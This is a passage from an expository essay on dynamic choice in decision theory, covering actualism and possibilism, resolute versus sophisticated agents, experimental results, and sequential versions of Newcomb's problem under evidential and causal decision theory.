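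Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. It implies that the professor has no duty to help the student, simply because the professor is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

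Jackson and Pargetter reply that how to evaluate options is a separate question from which options to compare, in a passage that the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reproduces. If we compare whole courses of action, the murderer ought to kill nobody, and the professor ought to accept and write. If we compare only accepting and declining, she ought to decline.

She then seems to have two obligations that she can't fulfil together. Jackson and Pargetter's answer, reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that she can still do everything she ought to do. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review, so if she did accept and write it, she would no longer be obliged to decline. This solution rejects a principle that most people find obvious, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.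 Jackson and Pargetter hold that she ought to accept and write, but not that she ought to accept.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. Whether Andy plays video games tonight or reads the philosopher Peter Singer, he could donate to charity tomorrow, but he will donate only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits the video games because the best plan that includes them, playing and then donating, is as good as the best plan without them. This is the same error as comparing the gyms with the woman's later behaviour held fixed.

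### What the agent can control now

Smith showed that actualists must be careful about which acts they predict. In Smith's example, a driver in a tunnel is stuck behind a slow lorry. She is about to change lanes, which is illegal, and she isn't going to accelerate. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because this would disrupt the traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she did both, she would hit the lorry. She should instead choose the lane and the speed together, since she controls both at that moment.

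*Securitism* extends this idea to later acts. A course of action counts as an option only if the agent could bring it about by what she intends now. She should predict everything else about her future, as she would predict other people's behaviour.

Suppose that if the professor accepts, there is only a 1/6 chance that she will also make a definite decision to write the review, for example by setting aside an afternoon for it. If she makes that decision, she will write the review with probability 0.6. Otherwise she never will. The overall probability of writing is 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1, as before, so accepting is still worth 1. But accepting *and* deciding to write is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than the 5 from declining, so she should do both if she can make that decision now. The earlier calculation treated her decision as something to predict, like her later act, although the decision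 was hers to make.

The 0.6 is how often she carries out such decisions, which she can check against her record. If she has carried out fewer than half of them, she should decline.

Securitism still excuses people for bad behaviour that their present intentions can't prevent. It can also give advice that later reverses, as Jacob Ross shows with the case of Sally, whom Satanists will kidnap and corrupt. Whatever she intends today, she will kill at least one person five years from now, but she can ensure now that she doesn't kill two. When the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. On one version of securitism, as of today she ought to kill one person five years from now, but on the day she ought to kill nobody. Ross therefore proposes that at every time she ought to be doing the best she can at that time. Securitists can reply that nothing she does today would prevent the killing,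 so she has to take it as given when choosing today. This seems right for a present choice, and it doesn't excuse her on the day.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists met the same problem in work on saving, addiction and gambling. Rollback assumes that an agent is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the acts in the plan it judges best in advance are also the acts it judges best when the time comes. If the agent also does what it judges best, its forecast of its later acts will match its plan.

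People whose tastes change may not meet the condition. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, repeat Hammond's 1976 example of a man who is thinking of trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. But once he starts, he will be addicted and will prefer to continue. If we value these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 by his present tastes, his problem has the same structure as the professor's.

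Robert Strotz had analysed such conflicts in 1955, for consumers who plan to save and later prefer to spend. He thought that a consumer who sees the conflict coming can either bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Later writers distinguish three types of agent:

| | What he expects to do after starting | Present choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stop, wrongly | Start | 0 |
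| Sophisticated | Continue | Refuse | 5 |
| Resolute | Stop, rightly | Start | 10 |

A *naive* agent chooses the plan that looks best now and doesn't foresee that he will abandon it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts his later preferences and chooses the best plan that he expects to carry out. A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if he would prefer something else when the time comes. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

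Resolution differs from binding oneself in advance. A resolute Odysseus would not have needed the ropes to sail past the Sirens. Suppose the professor promises her head of department a draft by Friday. If the promise raises her probability of writing to 0.9 but causes worry that lowers her utility by 2, accepting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. A sophisticated professor would make the promise, but a resolute one wouldn't need it to carry out her plan.

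Caferra and colleagues define dynamic consistency by behaviour, so that a person is consistent if she later does what she planned. Sophisticated and resolute agents are both consistent in this sense. But a resolute agent's later preferences may conflict with her plan, so she can be inconsistent if consistency is defined by judgement.

Plans and later preferences can also conflict when tastes stay the same. Many people prefer £3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of £4,000, but prefer a 0.2 chance of £4,000 to a 0.25 chance of £3,000. This pattern, called the *common ratio effect*, violates expected utility theory because the second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four.

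Suppose someone with these preferences enters a game that has a 0.75 chance of ending at once with no payout. If it continues, she chooses between the £3,000 and the gamble. Before the game starts, she prefers a plan to gamble, since a 0.2 chance of £4,000 appeals to her more than a 0.25 chance of £3,000. If the game continues, she prefers the certain £3,000. A naive player plans to gamble and then changes her mind. A sophisticated player expects to change her mind and might pay someone beforehand to lock in the gamble. A resolute player sticks to the plan and gambles without paying anyone.

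In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond ruled out such preferences with two assumptions that he later used for truncated trees: only consequences matter, and people treat the rest of a tree as a new tree. McClennen rejects the second assumption. He thinks that having adopted a plan can be a reason to carry it out, so a person in the middle of a tree need not choose as if the tree began there.

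It is hard to see why someone should stick to a plan she now thinks is worse than the alternative. McClennen answers that people who can do so fare better by their own standards than those who must give up the best plan or pay to bind themselves to it. This is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is still disputed whether it is also a reason to gamble once she can take the £3,000 instead.

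### Does any approach break the identity?

All three agents can use the same conditional utilities. For the professor, accepting is worth 10 if she later writes the review and 0 if she doesn't. The agents differ only in the weight they give to writing it. A sophisticated professor with her present habits gives it a weight of 0.1, so accepting has an expected utility of 1. A naive professor and a resolute one both give it a weight of 1, so the expected utility is 10. Each calculation satisfies the identity, but the naive professor's is based on a false forecast.

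She would break the identity if she valued accepting at 10 while admitting that she would write with probability 0.1. A possibilist can avoid this mistake by agreeing that accepting has an expected utility of 1, while holding that her obligations depend on the utility of accepting *and writing*, which is 10. A professor can't make herself resolute by putting a weight of 1 into the formula, because the weight has to match how likely she actually is to write.

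Changing tastes create a further problem, because consistent conditioning requires one utility function throughout. Suppose that, once addicted, the man will value continuing at 8 and stopping at 3. An analyst who rolls back the tree with these later utilities will value starting the drug at 8 and refusing it at 5, and so advise him to start. The later utilities correctly predict that he will continue, but his present utility for continuing is 0. He should use his later tastes to predict the act and his present tastes to value it. Ordinary rollback uses his present tastes for both, so it wrongly predicts that he will stop and values starting at 10.

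People who show the common ratio effect don't value prospects by averaging utilities, so the identity doesn't describe their values, whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute.

### Choosing plans or choosing decisions

In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) argues that the objects of rational choice are plans. Standard decision theory picks acts one at a time by their expected values. A good plan may contain an act that this theory would reject when the act is considered alone, such as the professor's accepting the review. Researchers who design planning programs often apply the theory to plans instead of acts. Pollock points out that they can't justify this by appealing to the standard theory, because the two versions sometimes conflict. On his view, a single act is rational if a rationally chosen plan prescribes it.

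But he argues that outside toy examples there is no well-defined best plan, and that it would be unreasonable to require anyone to find one. His alternative is "locally global planning", in which an agent keeps improving an overall plan piece by piece.

Programs of this kind usually value a plan by what would happen if the agent carried it out, which would give the professor's plan a value of 10. But the option she has now is to adopt the plan, and with a follow-through rate of 0.6, adopting it is worth 6. Pollock similarly criticizes standard decision theory for overlooking the possibility that an agent will be unable to perform an act, or even to try. He says theories of planning need the same correction.

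Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, instead limits a person's options to the decisions she can make at present. He argues that what someone rationally ought to do should depend on her beliefs and desires at the time, and should be something she can do and believes she can do. A present decision meets these conditions, but an act next month does not, because she may change her mind before then or something may stop her.

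On Hedden's view, the professor should compare *deciding to decline* with *deciding to accept and write*, and value each by what is likely to follow. With the figures above, the first is worth 5 and the second 6. So a theory that evaluates only present decisions can still recommend starting a plan, if the decision sufficiently influences what she will do.

Hedden also concludes that a sequence of acts can't be irrational as a whole. Some philosophers argue that certain preferences are irrational because they lead a person, over time, to act to her own disadvantage. Hedden objects that nobody chooses the whole sequence. This objection doesn't apply to the case of the trader who exploited the firm's conflicting figures for the survey, since he offered all five transactions together, but Hedden has a separate objection to arguments about bets offered together. On Hedden's view, the naive drug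 user can still be criticised for believing that he would stop, even though each decision he makes seems best to him at the time.

Hedden thinks past plans have no authority beyond their effect on the agent's present beliefs and desires. McClennen thinks they can have further authority. This seems to be the deepest disagreement in the debate, and the identity can't help resolve it, because it takes the probability of the later act as given and doesn't show whether the agent would have a good reason to perform that act.

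### Better and worse future selves

The drug user should value addiction by his present tastes, but present tastes aren't always a better guide than later ones. Someone who takes a wine-tasting course expects her preferences to change, and may trust the new ones more than those she has now.

Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, builds a theory of strategies around this difference. In the usual account, a strategy specifies an act for each external situation, as when the firm decides to launch if the verdict is favourable. Spohn thinks that it should specify an act for each *decision situation* the agent may be in, which includes its beliefs and desires at the time. If δ is a possible later decision situation, and s(δ) is what the strategy s prescribes there, the standard value of a strategy that begins with the act a is

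EU(s) = Σ over δ of P(δ | a) × EU(s(δ) in δ)

This formula works when δ differs from the present only in what the agent has learned or done. For the firm, the possible values of δ are its positions after each verdict. The formula fails for the drug user because it would measure the value of his addiction from the addict's point of view.

In Spohn's solution, the agent judges in advance whether each possible future self would have a superior, an inferior or an incomparable point of view. Learning something or getting an education leads to a superior point of view, while forgetting or being brainwashed leads to an inferior one. Some changes of taste lead to an incomparable one. Roughly, an agent should seek superior points of view, guard against inferior ones and not worry about the rest. This explains why people put on glasses, write things down before they forget them and, if they have given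 up smoking, refuse the next cigarette even though they would enjoy it.

The proposal gives a reason to plan in some cases and to defer to the later self in others. The professor should try to bind a later self who is merely lazy. If she might later discover that the paper is plagiarised, she should leave her later self free to stop. The firm's directors are a mixed case, because after the survey they will know more about the product but may still be too fond of it. They could agree now on a rule that depends on the survey's result and not on their fondness. Spohn acknowledges that his theory remains formal until someone explains what makes one position superior to another. Without that explanation, a stubborn person could dismiss any change of mind as inferior.

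### What people do in experiments

If most people were resolute, analysts could value a plan by its best outcome and would rarely be wrong. Experiments have tested this with choices about money.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles that together rule out the common ratio effect. Their experiment used real money and assumed none of the four. The principle that failed was *timing independence*. In the game described earlier, it requires people to make the same choice whether they commit beforehand or wait to see if the game continues. Most theories of the common ratio effect accept this principle. Because it failed, an analyst can't safely infer what people will do later from the plan they would choose now.

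Hey and Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?*, tried to find out which type each person was. They describe the experiment in more detail in an earlier version, *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009). Seventy-one subjects in Rome each faced 27 problems. In each problem, the subject divided €40 between left and right, and a random draw with known probabilities selected one side. The subject then divided the money on that side between two further options, and a second draw determined how much she won. At the end, the experimenters paid her for one problem chosen at random.

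In one problem, left had a probability of 0.7 in the first draw and, if it came up, 0.7 again in the second. Hey and Panaccione calculated how a moderately cautious person who misweighted probabilities would divide the money, depending on her type. If she were naive or resolute, she would put about €29 on left at first. After a draw of left, the resolute person would put about €24 of that €29 on the likelier option, as planned, but the naive person would put only €16 on it. A sophisticated person would expect that change and put only €23 on left at first. The experiment also allowed for *myopic* people, who treat each decision as if it were the last.

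For each subject, they worked out which type best fitted her choices:

| | All subjects | Subjects who clearly departed from expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 39 (55%) | 24 (69%) |
| Sophisticated | 16 (23%) | 7 (20%) |
| Naive | 9 (13%) | 2 (6%) |
| Myopic | 7 (10%) | 2 (6%) |
| Total | 71 | 35 |

The second column is more informative because an expected utility maximiser's plan and later choice agree anyway. The labels in the first column are often uncertain, since one type fitted significantly better than all the others for only 36 of the 71 subjects. Of these 36, 61 per cent were resolute.

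Caferra and colleagues repeated the experiment with unknown probabilities, which subjects had to estimate by watching a box of coloured squares that kept changing places. The researchers classified 33 of the 58 paid subjects as maximising expected utility, 21 as resolute, 3 as myopic and 1 as sophisticated. Without payment, the share of resolute subjects fell from 36 to 24 per cent.

Expected utility is a special case of the study's model of resolute subjects, so it should hardly ever fit better than that model before any penalty for complexity. Yet it fits far better for many subjects, and for more than a dozen of the paid subjects, the resolute model's estimates are the same four round numbers. The fitting procedure may have stopped at its starting values, in which case these figures probably undercount resolute people.

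In both experiments, sophisticated choice, which economists usually assume, was much less common than resolute choice. But the subjects had little temptation to abandon their plans, because they made the second decision soon after the first and changing course meant only moving a few euros from one side to the other. The gym members who overestimated their attendance had to travel across town week after week. The professor's position is more like theirs, so her own record with reviews is better evidence of what she will do than the behaviour of students dividing €40.

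## Does the requirement hold when acts are evidence about the world?

In the firm's case, a launch was evidence about the product because the directors saw the survey result before deciding. Nobody disputes that sort of reasoning. But a present choice can also be evidence about things it has no effect on, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent should count that evidence when choosing. The identity for averaging over later acts can't settle this dispute either, because the two main theories of choice use different probabilities in it. Both theories also have difficulties with multi-stage problems.

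### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has already made her prediction, so the agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

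Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. In *evidential decision theory*, an act's value is its expected utility, calculated with the agent's probabilities conditional on performing it. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so an evidential agent takes one box. In *causal decision theory*, an act's value depends on what it would bring about. If x is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000x. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever x is, so a causal agent takes both.

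With s for a state that the act cannot influence, the two formulas are

Evidential: V(a) = Σ over s of P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Causal: U(a) = Σ over s of P(s) × u(a, s)

They give the same value if the act is no evidence about the state.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that the predictor can be much less reliable than this. With these payoffs, an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter think such problems are fairly common, for instance when employers predict whether employees will be trustworthy. They cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

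### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Richard Jeffrey's theory is the best-known version of evidential decision theory. It assigns values to propositions, and the value of a proposition measures how good it would be to learn that it is true. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, state its central rule. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

V(X or Y) = P(X | X or Y) × V(X) + P(Y | X or Y) × V(Y)

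Suppose that after doing a, the agent will do either b or c. Let X be "the agent does a and then b" and Y be "the agent does a and then c". "X or Y" is then just "the agent does a", and the rule becomes

V(a) = P(b | a) × V(a and b) + P(c | a) × V(a and c)

This is the identity for averaging over later acts. An evidential agent therefore can't reject the requirement without rejecting Jeffrey's theory. The rule doesn't specify how the agent should evaluate a whole sequence of acts and observations, and there is more than one way to do it.

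### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

The computer scientists Everitt, Leike and Hutter model an agent that alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state of the world may affect both what the agent observes and what it does. They find that evidential theory has two natural extensions to this setting.

Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next act, e the next observation and π the agent's policy for later acts. The *action-based* value is

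V(h, a) = Σ over e of P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

and the *policy-based* value is

V(h, a) = Σ over e of P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

In both formulas, V(h, a, e) is the value of following π from then on. The only difference is that the policy-based agent also conditions on its later acts when it predicts the next observation.

In one of their examples, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. At the start, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the agent gives itself an even chance of taking one box. The predictor is right with probability 0.99.

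| Policy | Action-based | Policy-based | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

In the first row, the action-based agent gives itself an even chance of seeing a full box, because the act of looking is not evidence about the contents. The policy-based agent reasons that if it will take one box after looking, the predictor probably foresaw this and filled the box.

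The action-based formula mixes two treatments of later acts. Its weight, P(e | h, a), averages over everything the agent might do later, but the value it multiplies assumes that the agent will follow π. Consistent conditioning requires both to refer to the same later acts, so 500,000 is not the utility of looking conditional on taking one box afterwards. The policy-based figure of 990,000 is. Since the agent is equally likely to take one box or both after looking, the identity values looking at 0.5 × 990,000 + 0.5 × 11,000 = 500,500. (The action-based figures have the same average, but only because the transparent box adds 1,000 whether the other is full or empty.)

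The two versions agree about a policy if the agent is certain to follow it, because conditioning on something certain changes nothing. Suppose the agent will take one box after looking with probability p, and the predictor is still 99 per cent reliable for either choice. The box is then full with probability 0.01 + 0.98p. The action-based value of looking and taking one box is 500,000 when p is 0.5, 892,000 when p is 0.9 and 990,000 when p is 1. But Everitt and colleagues rule out certainty because an agent can't condition on an act with probability zero, so in their model the two versions can come close but need not match.

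An agent that looks will want both boxes whatever it sees, because the transparent box then adds 1,000. The policy-based and action-based agents therefore both refuse to look and take one box, but they would pay different amounts to avoid looking. If avoiding it cost 600,000, not looking would be worth 390,000. The policy-based agent would pay, since it values looking and then taking both boxes at 11,000. The action-based agent values this at 501,000, so it would look.

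The earlier result that free information can never make an agent that chooses well worse off assumed that each state has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. That isn't true for an evidential agent here. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2022) uses a similar case against evidential theory. The agent is playing for a poor orphan, Oliver, and must take one of two boxes. Box M always contains $10 more than box L. If the predictor expected the agent to take L, she put $100 in L, and otherwise she left L empty. She is right 90 per cent of the time, so by evidential theory L is worth $90 and M is worth $20.

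Oliver can see inside the boxes and begs the agent to take M, as he would whatever he saw. If he is allowed to describe the contents, the agent will take M, which it values in advance at 20. If the agent can keep him quiet by taking $60 from him, it will do so, because it values that at 90 − 60 = 30. Oliver then ends up $70 poorer than if the agent had listened, whatever the predictor did.

### Supposing an act and conditioning on one

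A causal agent values an act by supposing that it performs it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, writes this as

U(a) = Σ over w of P(w // a) × V(w)

Here w is a complete description of how things might turn out, V(w) is how good that would be, and P(w // a) is the probability of w when we suppose that the agent does a. When we suppose an act, we hold fixed whatever the act cannot influence, such as the contents of the predictor's boxes.

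For any one act a, these probabilities obey the ordinary laws. If we write Pₐ for them, the usual proof gives

U(a) = Σ over b of Pₐ(b) × [ Σ over s of Pₐ(s | b) × u(a, b, s) ]

So the identity also holds in causal theory, provided that the agent supposes its present act and then *conditions* on the later one. Supposing both acts at once instead measures how good a plan would be if the agent carried it out.

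The firm's survey shows how conditioning on a launch differs from supposing one. If we suppose that the firm buys the survey and then condition on a launch, we can infer that the verdict was favourable, so the branch is worth 59. If we suppose both the purchase and the launch, the launch is no evidence about the verdict, and the branch is worth 5. That is the right value for buying the survey and launching whatever the verdict, but multiplying 5 by the 0.5 probability of a launch would repeat the mistake of the uninformed launch. To value the firm's actual plan by supposition, we have to suppose the whole rule of launching only after a favourable verdict, which gives 27, as before.

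The distinction can change a causal agent's choice when there is a predictor. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, before the predictor acts, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it signs, it will take one box and the predictor will know this, so signing is worth $700,000. If it refuses, it will take both. Everitt and colleagues value refusing at $501,000 for a causal agent, which assumes an even chance of a full box.

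Those odds don't apply to an agent that knows it will take both boxes. Conditional on that later act, the box is full with probability 0.01, and refusing is worth only 11,000. The agent should sign on either figure, but if the contract cost 600,000, signing would be worth 400,000, which is more than 11,000 but less than the other figure. By the identity, the agent should use 11,000 and sign.

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, finds a similar discrepancy behind an argument by Jack Spencer. Spencer described a sequence of choices in which standard causal theory violates a principle that he thinks rational agents obey. Rothfus traces the violation to the different ways causal theorists usually value present and future acts. A version of the theory that values both in the same way satisfies the principle in Spencer's case, but Rothfus shows that this version still violates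 the principle in other cases.

Everitt and colleagues give causal theory only one sequential extension. They take the action-based formula and suppose the next act instead of conditioning on it. Supposing later acts as well would not change the probabilities for the next observation, because a supposed act is no evidence about anything before it.

However, their formula still treats acts the agent has already performed as evidence, which causes trouble when a payoff is delayed. Suppose the agent chooses its boxes now and opens them one step later. When it uses the formula to value the second step, it conditions on the choice already made, so it expects 990,000 after taking one box and 11,000 after taking both. Reasoning backward from these values, the supposedly causal agent takes one box just because the payment comes late. This doesn't happen in their examples, where the first act is no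 evidence about the hidden state. The agent could avoid the problem by using Pₐ for the whole calculation.

### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, used a two-stage problem called Newcomb Insurance against causal theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, discusses it in detail. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75. A bet on inaccuracy wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

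| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet on accuracy | 125 | −75 |
| Take one box, bet on inaccuracy | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet on accuracy | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet on inaccuracy | 175 | −25 |

We can start with the bet. If the agent thinks the prediction was accurate with probability r, betting on accuracy is worth 100r − 75 and betting on inaccuracy is worth 75 − 100r. The agent should bet on accuracy if r is above 0.75, and in this problem the predictor was almost certainly right.

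Let x be the probability, before the agent chooses its boxes, that the predictor expected it to take one box. If the agent will bet on accuracy, taking one box is worth 125x − 75(1 − x) = 200x − 75 and taking both is worth 25, so one box is better if x is above 0.5. If the agent will bet on inaccuracy, taking one box is worth 75 and taking both is worth 200x − 25, so one box is better if x is below 0.5. So the best choice of boxes depends on how the agent will bet later.

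Whatever the predictor did, each plan that includes a bet on accuracy pays less than some other plan. Taking one box and betting on accuracy pays 50 less than taking both boxes and betting on inaccuracy. Taking both boxes and betting on accuracy pays 50 less than taking one box and betting on inaccuracy. Yet when the time comes to bet, the agent will bet on accuracy.

The identity holds at both stages, but the agent's probabilities change between them, which causes the trouble. When a causal agent *supposes* that it takes one box, x stays the same, but x rises almost to 1 once the agent has *learned* that it took one box. With x at 0.5, the agent would value taking one box at 75 if it were going to bet on inaccuracy and at 25 if it were going to bet on accuracy. After it takes the box, the values are about 75 for betting on inaccuracy and 125 for betting on accuracy. An evidential agent conditions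 on the act from the start, so its values are about 75 and 125 both before and after.

Conditioning consistently requires using one probability function throughout. A causal agent choosing its boxes should therefore predict its later bet using the probabilities it will have then, but value the outcome using the probabilities it has now. The drug user likewise had to separate his later tastes from his present ones.

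Ahmed criticizes the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows that a particular alternative would make it better off. He argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Since causal theory recommends a sequence that violates the principle, he concludes that causal theorists have no good reason to rely on it for single acts either.

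### What the agent can control

Schwarz replies that the principle is plausible for single acts because an agent should make the best of the situation it is in, and that this doesn't extend to sequences. At each stage, the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like the acts of another person. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting but both would do better if they cooperated. A player who defects knows of better combinations of acts, but can't bring them about alone. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also uses this game to separate the two theories. If the players think alike, one player's cooperation may be strong evidence that the other will cooperate, although it does nothing to cause it.)

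By the same reasoning, an agent that has taken one box and bet on accuracy has nothing to regret. It would have made $175 by taking both boxes and betting on inaccuracy, but if it had taken both, it would still have bet on accuracy and made only $25.

To find what a causal agent should do at the first stage, Schwarz looks for a *stable* choice, one that still looks best once the agent expects to make it. If the agent expects to take one box and bet on accuracy, taking one box is worth 125 and taking both is worth 25. If it expects to take both, taking both is worth 25 and taking one box is worth −75. Each choice is therefore stable. Schwarz prefers a version of causal theory that picks the best stable choice, which here is taking one box.

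If the agent could choose a whole plan at once, no plan would be stable. An agent that expected to take one box would do best to take both, and one that expected to take both would do best to take one, in each case betting on inaccuracy. Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin to choose the boxes. The predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. The only stable plan is then to toss the coin and bet on inaccuracy, which is worth 75. An agent making the two choices separately can settle on taking one box and betting on accuracy, which is worth 125.

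In Newcomb Insurance, an agent would be worse off with the power to commit itself to a plan. The predictor fills the box for an agent that can settle on taking one box, which an agent in control of both stages cannot do. The professor who doesn't write reviews, by contrast, would benefit from a way to bind herself. Schwarz thinks the intuition in favour of planning ahead comes from ordinary cases, where having more control doesn't mean having worse options.

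### Schwarz's lemma

Schwarz also proves that under certain conditions a causal agent will keep to its plan. Suppose that no relevant information arrives between the choices, that the agent's basic desires stay the same, and that a plan has the highest expected utility given that the agent will carry it out. The lemma establishes that the continuation of the plan still has the highest expected utility given this. It needs two assumptions about supposition:

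1. *No-Backtracking*: given that the agent performs certain earlier acts, supposing later acts does not change the earlier ones.
2. *Similarity*: if A is certain on the supposition that B, then supposing B has the same effect as supposing A and B together.

The proof compares the plan only with other plans that begin the same way. By No-Backtracking, supposing only the continuation leaves the shared beginning in place. By Similarity, this amounts to supposing the whole plan. Since the plan is better than these alternatives, its continuation must also be better than theirs.

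The lemma covers whole continuations, but the agent chooses one act at a time. To show that each single act is also best, Schwarz needs two further assumptions. *Future Determinacy* means that the agent is always sure what it would do later if it made a given choice now. *Strong Centring* means that if the agent is certain it will make a given choice and then follow the plan, it is certain it would follow the plan if it made that choice. Schwarz calls Strong Centring debatable and doesn't think Future Determinacy is plausible in general, though it often holds for an agent that knows it will choose rationally. Future Determinacy is close to rollback's assumption that later acts have probability zero or one.

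How much this helps depends on the version of causal theory. If every stable choice is permissible, continuing a permissible plan remains permissible. An agent could then toss the coin and bet on inaccuracy, even in Newcomb Insurance. But if only the best stable choice is permissible, the agent may have to abandon its plan.

In Schwarz's example, the agent may press two buttons, one after the other. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If the predictor expected anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only stable plan is to press both for $10. Pressing only the first isn't stable, because an agent that expected to do this would get $15 by pressing neither. But once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer press neither. Stopping for $12 has then become stable,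 and it is better than pressing the second button too for $10.

### Deciding before the prediction

Schwarz's answer to Ahmed depends on what the agent controls at each stage, which depends partly on when the agent decides. Spohn (2012), previously a committed two-boxer, uses this link between control and timing in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* to argue that even a causal agent should take one box.

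He starts with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay an agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, it intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make the agent feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether the agent drinks. An agent that leaves the decision until noon has no reason to drink, since the payment is already settled by then. If it expects to reason this way, it seems unable to form the intention tonight.

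Spohn separates the act of drinking from the decision to drink. If the agent really decides before midnight and refuses to reconsider, its decision causes both the payment and the drinking. It should then compare deciding to drink with deciding not to, and choose the first, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If a causal agent's decision influenced the prediction, the agent should decide to take one box.

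The argument is weaker for Newcomb's problem, because the agent seems to start deliberating only when it faces the boxes. Spohn has to suppose that the agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. If the agent makes up its mind only after the prediction, its decision can't have caused the prediction, and a causal agent should still take both boxes.

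### Paying to swap boxes

Gallow describes a sequence in which causal theory loses money without any change in the agent's desires. There are three boxes, and the predictor fills them according to which one she expects the agent to end up with:

| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A contains | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Box B contains | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Box C contains | −100 | 100 | 0 |

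She is right with probability 0.8 and makes each of the two possible mistakes with probability 0.1. The agent first picks a box for free, and can then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A).

Suppose the agent picks box A. It can no longer end up with C, so the predictor expected C with probability 0.1. Box B contains $100 more than box A if she expected A or B, and $200 less if she expected C. Swapping therefore has an expected gain of 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70 and costs $60. This holds however likely the agent thinks it is to swap, and the same reasoning applies to the other boxes, so a causal agent always pays to swap. Its final box is worth nothing on average, so it loses $60. It could have had the same box for free by picking it first and keeping it. An evidential agent expects $0 if it keeps its box and −$60 if it swaps, so it keeps the box.

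Gallow accepts this result and defends causal theory anyway. If an agent can't bind its later self, its earlier and later selves are like separate people who each choose rationally but together produce a bad outcome. He calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Meacham had already criticised this sort of defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). He examines the claim that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves, shows that it has surprising implications for other debates, and suggests rejecting it.

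Schwarz objects in *More troublesome sequential choices* that a tragedy of the commons needs people with different aims, and here both selves have the same aim, which is for the agent to make as much money as possible. Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is always right, an agent that will swap finds −100 in its first box, while an agent that will keep its box finds 0. The arrangement favours the evidential agent.

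This explains why the first box is so poor, but the agent still pays $60 for a box it could have had for nothing. Schwarz's earlier point about control seems the better defence. An agent that picked B at the start would then pay to swap it for C. But someone who accepts this defence can't fault evidential theory merely because it leads to avoidable losses over a sequence of choices. Gallow draws this conclusion and gives up such an argument against evidential theory.

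### When evidential agents keep to their plans

Rothfus showed in 2020 that evidential agents can be dynamically inconsistent too. Huttegger and Rothfus explain that this depends on what a plan means. In Jeffrey's theory only propositions have values, so an agent must turn a plan such as "if the box is full, take both" into a proposition before valuing the plan.

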